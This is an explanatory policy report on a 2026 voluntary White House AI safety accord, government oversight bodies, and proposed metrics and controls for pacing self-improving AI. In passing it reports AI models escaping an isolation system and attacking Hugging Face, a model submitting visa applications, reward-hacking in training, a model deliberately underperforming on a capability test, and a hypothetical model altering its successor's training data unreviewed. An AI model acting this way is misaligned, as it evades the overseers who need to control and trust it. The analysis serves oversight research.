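On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on AI safety. Each company promised to monitor its own models, have an outsider check the monitoring, and make a board committee responsible for following up. Seventeen days earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. Trump had rejected that idea, and the Accord sets no limit on how fast AI may advance.

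"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. But on the day of the signing, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Accord therefore applies to today's frontier models as well as any far more capable successors.

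### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The same six companies agreed deadlines with the government in December, when the White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

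Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both build AI models and rent computing power to other developers, so the Accord lacks two companies that could help confirm a pause. Nvidia could also help because it knows who buys its chips, but it has no obligations under the Accord as a chip supplier. Smaller American developers such as Thinking Machines are also outside the agreement, as are all Chinese developers.

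### The four layers and their deadlines

The Accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The signatories set no dates for these layers until 3 December.

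| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
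| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But accountants apply rules that an outside body wrote, and regulators inspect the audit firms. Under the Accord, each company appears to set its own minimum standards, and it chooses its own auditor.

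Some of the deadlines are also not firm. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that hired one on 31 December and still had no audit report a year later would have kept its promise. The auditor may also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit.

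One of the Accord's stated aims is to give the public confidence in the technology. The public will see the roadmaps, but the Accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

### How much of self-improving AI the Accord covers

The phrase "during training and deployment" covers models that a company has not released. This makes the Accord broader than the European Union's AI Act, which excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the signatories did not define "deployment", so a company could argue that it means release to customers and excludes a finished model that only its own researchers use. A company could also argue that a test is neither training nor deployment, but that would be a strange reading, because the companies promised to stop their models from hacking or getting into other systems "in unintended ways", and OpenAI's models did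 that during a test in July.

The Accord does not mention automated AI R&D. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, and a company could add automated research to that list. The promise about hacking would not necessarily help, because a model with permission to edit its successor's training data can corrupt the data without breaking into anything.

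The companies' only promises about speed were to resolve problems promptly and to update their standards as models become more capable, so a company could double its rate of progress and still comply. The six also agreed to meet regularly to work on safety standards and best practices, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They could discuss pacing at those meetings, but agreements to limit speed carry the most antitrust risk, and the Accord doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits.

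The Accord requires reports to the company's own board committee. It does not require anyone to tell the government about an incident, and it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. The companies promised that problems would be "remediated", which could mean halting a run or adjusting a monitor while training continues.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

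The Force first acted before it had formally adopted a charter. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. In response, the Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour involving their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

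The warning partly fills the gap in the Accord, though it came without a stated penalty. The administration had already used a procurement law to punish Anthropic and an export rule to shut off its models, so a company has reason to take the warning seriously but cannot know in advance what penalty it would face.

Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). He is an awkward choice because his memo on Anthropic used the company's remarks in contract talks as evidence against it, and companies that sell to the Pentagon would now be reporting such incidents to him. Aviation has a better arrangement. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information with the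 regulator. A similar body for AI could not easily hide which company a report came from, but it could at least have no role in buying from the companies or punishing them.

The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. One of these areas, "model control and accountability", is close to the subject of losing control of AI. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are running a separate working group on the Accord.

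The working relationship has had some practical use. When the companies met the Force on 3 December, they also discussed the weaknesses in cryptography that AI developers had found. Both sides repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the New York Times reported the request for a pause in research into such weaknesses.

### CAISSI and the White House

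The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could provide the technical knowledge that the Force lacks. CAISSI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

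PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns because CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Testers are useful only if they can deliver unwelcome results. The president has tied his reputation to the AI industry's success, so his staff might prefer not to hear that a leading American model is unsafe. They might also welcome a bad result for a company they dislike. If they pressure the testers in either direction, an informal reporting line makes that harder to trace because it may leave no written instructions. A centre without a permanent director also has nobody in a strong position to refuse. Outsiders can't check the results if CAISSI no longer publishes its work.

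According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards in June, soon after the Commerce Department forced the model offline. Staff who answered informally to the White House might find it harder to give such an inconvenient assessment.

A closer connection to the White House could also help, because CAISSI cannot order a company to do anything and a direct line might get an urgent warning to someone who can. A formal reporting line with published rules would be just as fast and would make interference easier to detect. Even if nobody interferes, a closer connection may make companies and foreign governments trust the centre's results less, which would matter if the centre ever had to confirm that American developers were keeping an agreement.

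### An example from February 2027

Suppose an auditor at one of the six companies finds on 15 February 2027 that a research model has been changing the data that will train its successor. Nobody has reviewed the changes, which may be harmless improvements or may pass on a flaw the developers have missed.

The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. If the company's standards require a person to approve changes to training data, changes made without that approval are clearly a failure. If the standards don't require approval, every control may be working as intended, and the auditor has found a serious problem that the audit does not strictly cover. The auditor might report it anyway.

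| Who | Would they find out? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Probably first | Investigate, and stop the run if the company has given them that power |
| Chief executive | Probably soon afterwards | Stop the run immediately |
| Board committee | Yes, since it receives the auditor's reports | Press the chief executive to fix the problem |
| Super Intelligence Force | Only if the company tells it | Demand a fix, with no stated power to stop training |
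| CAISSI | Only if the company or another official tells it | Test the model, if the company gives it access |
| The other five companies | Only if the company tells them | Look for the same fault in their own models |

The company might decide it had nothing to report to the Force. The October directive concerned rogue behaviour involving companies' products, and a research model used only inside the company is arguably not a product. The company might have to tell California under SB 53, but only if the changes counted as a critical safety incident.

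Delay is another problem. If the board committee first met on 31 January and meets every three months, its next meeting would be at the end of April, more than ten weeks after the discovery. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". If a generation takes six weeks, the altered successor could finish training and help build another model before the committee met. The committee could call an emergency meeting, but the Accord does not require one.

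The decision would therefore rest almost entirely with the chief executive, who would have to weigh an uncertain danger against the disadvantage of falling behind. The board could dismiss a chief executive who refused to act, but that threat is weak if the chief executive controls most of the shareholders' votes. The Accord does not require that any official be told of the decision or approve it.

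A few more sentences in the Accord would change this outcome considerably. The companies could promise that a person will review any change an AI system makes to its successor's training, that the auditor will report a failure to CAISSI within 72 hours, and that the run will stop until the auditor has confirmed a repair. Each company could make these promises on its own, which would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a joint pause.

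### The case for the Accord

Supporters can point to the accord's speed. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, whereas the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until a year after they began. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A short agreement is also easier to revise than a law, which is useful when nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model.

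The Accord also brought together people who had been arguing in public for months. In July, Zuckerberg had complained about his rivals' talk of doom. At the White House, he said that the public needed to be able to trust AI to do what its makers intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei, whose company was still fighting the Pentagon in court, also signed the Accord. In a stag hunt, a shared promise like this could build some confidence. So far, though, the companies have only assured one another that they will hire auditors, not that they will slow down.

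The Accord's signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress legislates, the companies will already have teams and auditors in place, and lawmakers will have some experience to draw on. The Accord's text is public, unlike the voluntary framework from August, which the government was keeping private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

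Public promises can also have some legal force even in a voluntary agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps lead the Force. The commission might bring a case against a company that advertised its independent audits but never commissioned one. A case over a poor audit would be much harder to bring, because the Accord does not define a good one.

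### The case against it

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but its terms set no penalty for a company that breaks it. It therefore could not stop companies from racing in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Robinson called it "no substitute for hard law" and said it gave the companies a lot of freedom, according to the Associated Press report *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (ABC News, 2026).

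The agreement is 308 words long. It does not specify how much access an auditor should have, what makes an auditor independent, or how serious a problem must be before the board hears of it. These details determine whether an audit finds anything. A company could satisfy the Accord with either an evaluator who has a desk in the office and the access of an employee, as Amodei proposed, or an auditor who sees only the documents the company chooses to hand over. The first might notice an unreviewed change to training data, but the second probably would not.

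The accord may also change little at the leading companies. Deutscher notes that the signatories already had several of the practices in place, and that these had not always worked. In July, OpenAI's models got past a system meant to isolate them from the internet. The December deadlines should matter more for any signatory that previously had no outside auditor or dedicated safety team.

Critics object to the "tremendous self-policing" for which Trump praised the companies. Self-policing relies on employees who can raise problems without fear. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the summer's attacks. Nine days later, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Their account may be incomplete, but the Accord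 asks companies to "empower" an internal safety team without protecting its members from dismissal.

A voluntary agreement might also delay the law that its supporters hope for. Companies can cite it as a reason to oppose stricter bills in Congress, and the administration has generally favored looser rules. It cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. The Force's 120 days also end before any auditor has to report, so officials may settle the government's approach without knowing whether the audits work.

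## Measuring the pace of AI progress so that limits could be set

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. Such an agreement needs a measure that several companies can share, as do the Institute for Progress's if-then rule and Amodei's speed limit. A good measure would track the danger, be hard to game, let outsiders check it and give warning early enough to act. By early December, nobody had suggested a measure that did all four.

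### The proposal

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

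They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He published OpenAI's scores, even though they showed competitors where the company stood, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

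### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's "surprise" is −ln *p*, which is large when *p* is small. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), where *n* = *N*.

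If each word is one token and a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1/4, its surprise is always ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It does as well as someone choosing between four equally likely words. If the probability is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because its surprises of 0.69 and 2.08 average 1.39.

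Researchers usually report the average surprise itself, which they call the loss or log-perplexity. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

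Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking companies not to cross common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

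A company can measure loss while it is still training a model, so perplexity, which is calculated from loss, could give early warning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". But one cannot tell from a perplexity score what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

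### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

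The first drawback is that pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists some of his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
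|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

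Companies could also game the measure, because the loss depends on how they train a model and format the test. A company facing a limit would want a worse score. If the test consisted of code, it could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model the missing skills after the test.

Even honest scores are hard to compare. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing by the number of characters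 instead would solve this problem, but outsiders would still need a fresh test text and access to unreleased models.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's experience supports him, because one of its training runs rewarded elaborate cheating and contributed to the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

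A cap might also slow progress less than its supporters hope. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure they would, a year's progress would take just under two years. Companies under a cap would probably put more effort into later training, which would shorten the delay.

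The two companies disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine measures of AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it is speeding up AI research.

### Counting computing power

Governments have more experience with limits based on the computing power used in a training run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, although companies were already turning to models that reason for longer before they answer.

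A compute threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to danger as companies learn to train capable models with less compute. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than that to train, and often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. A compute threshold does give early warning, because a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, and the data centre's owner could help to check.

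### METR's measurement of acceleration

The danger of recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, and METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

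METR found that Anthropic's scores on the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

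Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached the 80% figure. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but a rival asked to slow down because of this evidence could reasonably want to see it.

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company will count progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a company and an evaluator could honestly disagree about whether the company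 had crossed the threshold.

Cotra also shows why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Suppose better software and more computing power used to contribute equally, one unit each. If computing power still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total from two to four. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress without more computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates about 10 times as much, because new ideas also get harder to find. Limits based on overall progress would therefore apply only after AI had transformed the research.

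METR's evidence was also slow to arrive. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Staff surveys are quicker but weaker evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and said well-calibrated answers were hard to get.

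### Data that show no new speed-up

Acceleration is less clear across the industry as a whole. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. But this was before AI agents could do much research, and it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. As of August 2026, the Institute for Progress found no sign of a more recent acceleration in Epoch AI's data.

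In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used this history to question METR's explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Progress at the industry's frontier has not doubled in speed twice. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, which would explain its speedup without AI research agents.

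This account fits the timing well, and METR also suspected that other causes were at work in late 2025. It does not rule out METR's view that AI's help now sustains the faster pace, but most of the evidence for that view is secret. Scores over the next year could help show which view is right. Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present speed if nostalgebraist is right, but should accelerate again if AI's help compounds.

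Benchmarks may not stay useful for long enough to measure the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads while a person supervises and approves the work. The share was 26% in August. Tracking it could reveal, before progress visibly speeds up, that people are leaving the process. However, the share depends on how a company divides its work into tasks. A company close to a limit of 30% could split one AI-led project into several smaller tasks and record a person as leading some of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026)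 also points out that a person can approve work without understanding it. It adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of such measures would make it impose limits.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the researchers instead of the models. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors inside the company choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to a training method. The people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each part of the design, what the code does and how the team worked. They must also know the results well, but they don't have to explain causes of a model's behaviour that the field as a whole doesn't understand.

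If they fail, they must stop that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they correct the problem. They can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

Auditors would only need to examine a random sample of the work. If staff don't understand one in ten pieces, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one they don't understand (1 − 0.9²⁰). Some evidence suggests that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

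This kind of audit measures human oversight directly, which no benchmark does. Staff could still use AI to prepare a convincing explanation the night before, although they might learn something by doing so. A team could also understand every line of its training code and still miss a dangerous tendency in the model, since people don't have to explain what nobody in the field can explain. Fast progress that people understood would also pass the audit, even if society had no time to prepare for it.

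### Separating routine assistance from a closed loop

Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson separates routine AI development from true RSI and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. A configuration is how a company sets up AI in its research, including what the AI may change and who must approve the changes.

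The same agent might suggest code for a researcher to test, or it might edit its successor's training data, judge the result and start the next training run. Its perplexity and capability score are the same in both cases, but only in the second does it carry out a full cycle of AI improvement itself. A rule about how agents are used could therefore address a danger that these scores don't measure.

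*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes such a rule in detail. Before each project, people would sort the expected actions of an AI doing research into risk tiers. Routine work could go ahead at full speed, but the AI would need human approval to change how the company trains or evaluates the next model, and a person would have to approve every successor. All the AI's actions would pass through a single gateway that could block them and would keep a record of them outside the company. In the authors' own test on five hypothetical incidents, the structure stopped three before they took effect.

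Outsiders could check those records, but a company could satisfy the rule by having someone approve everything without understanding it. Audits that test whether approvers understand what they approve would help to expose this.

A waiting period doesn't require a capability score. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An evaluator could use dated records to check this. Two weeks might be too short, though. After its models first escaped, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to them.

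### Why researchers doubted red lines

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found seven participants through published work on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics.

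Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, citing one of the study's charts, report that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The counts probably use different categories. Neither is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, because most of those invited did not take part and many who did already worked on the subject. The interviews took place before the events of 2026.

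The participants were split on whether governments should set red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response, though almost all favoured transparency. One said the difficulty was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. An inspector would have nothing to measure if the limit were "stop before an intelligence explosion". A limit based on perplexity, such as "stop at a loss of 0.7", is easy to measure but would let through a dangerous model that got its abilities from reinforcement learning.

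### How the measures compare

| Measure | Tracks the danger? | Hard to game? | Can outsiders check it? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Partly; misses later training | No | Only with a shared test and access to the model | Yes, during pretraining |
| Computing power | Less each year | Fairly | Partly, through data centres | Yes, before training |
| Capability index | Fairly well, on well-defined tasks | Partly | Yes for public models | Only once a model exists |
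| Measured acceleration | Closely, if the cause is clear | Partly | Only with deep access | Probably not |
| Share of work AI leads | Partly | No | Not from published figures | Possibly |
| Comprehension audits | Tracks oversight, not capability | Partly | Yes, from inside | Yes, if frequent |
| Rules on configurations | Closely, for a closed loop | Partly; approval can be empty | Yes, with outside records | Yes |

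The ratings are rough, and most of these measures have never been tested on a company with a strong reason to cheat. The ratings suggest using the early, crude measures to decide when to inspect more closely, and basing the limit on what inspectors then find. For example, if the loss of a company's model fell faster than forecast, evaluators could check before the next training run whether staff understood recent changes and whether an AI could alter its successor's training without approval.

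This would partly answer the red-line objection, because the number would trigger an inspection and would not have to represent the danger itself. Someone would still need the power to stop the run after an inspection. The White House Accord leaves the decision to stop to the company, and Altman and Brockman did not say who should make it.

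## Agreement between the United States and China

Even if Congress gave an official the power to stop a training run, that power would apply only in the United States. No Chinese developer has signed the White House Accord, and an American regulator would struggle to enforce a speed limit on Chinese companies. A purely American slowdown would probably become harder to sustain the longer it lasted, because every strong Chinese model would give companies and politicians another reason to end it.

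### Whether China's refusal rules out a slowdown

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because he believed China would not pause. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios.

Amodei had taken a similar view in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he did not see how anyone could convince them to stop. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the difficulty of cooperating on a slowdown may be as hard to predict as the difficulty of aligning AI. By September, Amodei was proposing to negotiate with those countries.

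How much the United States would give up by slowing down depends first on the size of its lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Goldstein puts the United States ahead of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but warns that the lead may not last because it rests mainly on better access to computing power. Bessent sounded more confident about that access in November, when he said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than his September argument implies. But even without better chips of their own, Chinese developers can narrow the lead by renting computing power abroad, training their models on the answers of American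 ones, and finding better algorithms.

The length of the slowdown is equally important, as it was for OpenAI's pauses. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. The Americans would lose their lead in eight months if they stopped completely, or in 16 months if they halved their speed.

If AI has doubled American developers' speed but not yet Chinese developers', halving the American speed would leave the American lead unchanged. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before makes this a realistic possibility, although Chinese developers may be speeding up too. Slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to copy.

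Bessent's argument is weakest on what happens if China wins the race and loses control of its AI. Agents that escaped from a Chinese data centre could attack American companies as easily as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. To use invented figures, suppose each country that races has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would harm both. If both race, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If only the United States stops, it falls to 10%, and if both stop, it falls to almost zero. In this example, an American pause would leave much of the danger in place, as Bessent says, but it would remove about half of it. The United States would also gain from anything that slowed China down.

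### Amodei's three levels of agreement

In his September essay, Amodei described several levels of agreement that world leaders could sign, from easiest to hardest. ABC News sets out three of them.

The easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them. Neither government gains much from terrorists acquiring a new virus, so each has a reason to comply whatever the other does. Each can also test the other's public models by asking them dangerous questions. Secret military work would be much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

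The next level is testing models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. The two countries would have to agree on the tests and share at least the results, so each would learn what the other's best models can do. Testers with full access to a model might learn how to attack or even steal it, but they might miss something if their access is limited. A model can also hide its abilities. Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI told a model that it would be considered too powerful if it scored above 50%. The model answered only four of the ten questions correctly, although it reliably did better elsewhere.

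The hardest level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Inspectors would have to follow work inside the companies month after month, including work on models that nobody plans to release. The two governments would also need to agree on a measure of speed, and American companies have not yet agreed on one among themselves. The limit would restrict the work that each side thinks might decide the race, so the temptation to cheat and the fear that the other side is cheating would be greatest at this level.

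Amodei argued that a country would lose relatively little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer. The formula from Chan and colleagues can be used to roughly check the claim about strategic advantage. Suppose a Chinese developer follows the same path as an American one, six months behind, and its next doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Under the paper's average estimates, the American software is about 2.6 times as good as the Chinese software. If neither developer slows down, it will be about 10 times as good nine months later, because the leader reaches the fastest part of the curve first. If a limit held both to the same rate of growth, the ratio would stay at 2.6.

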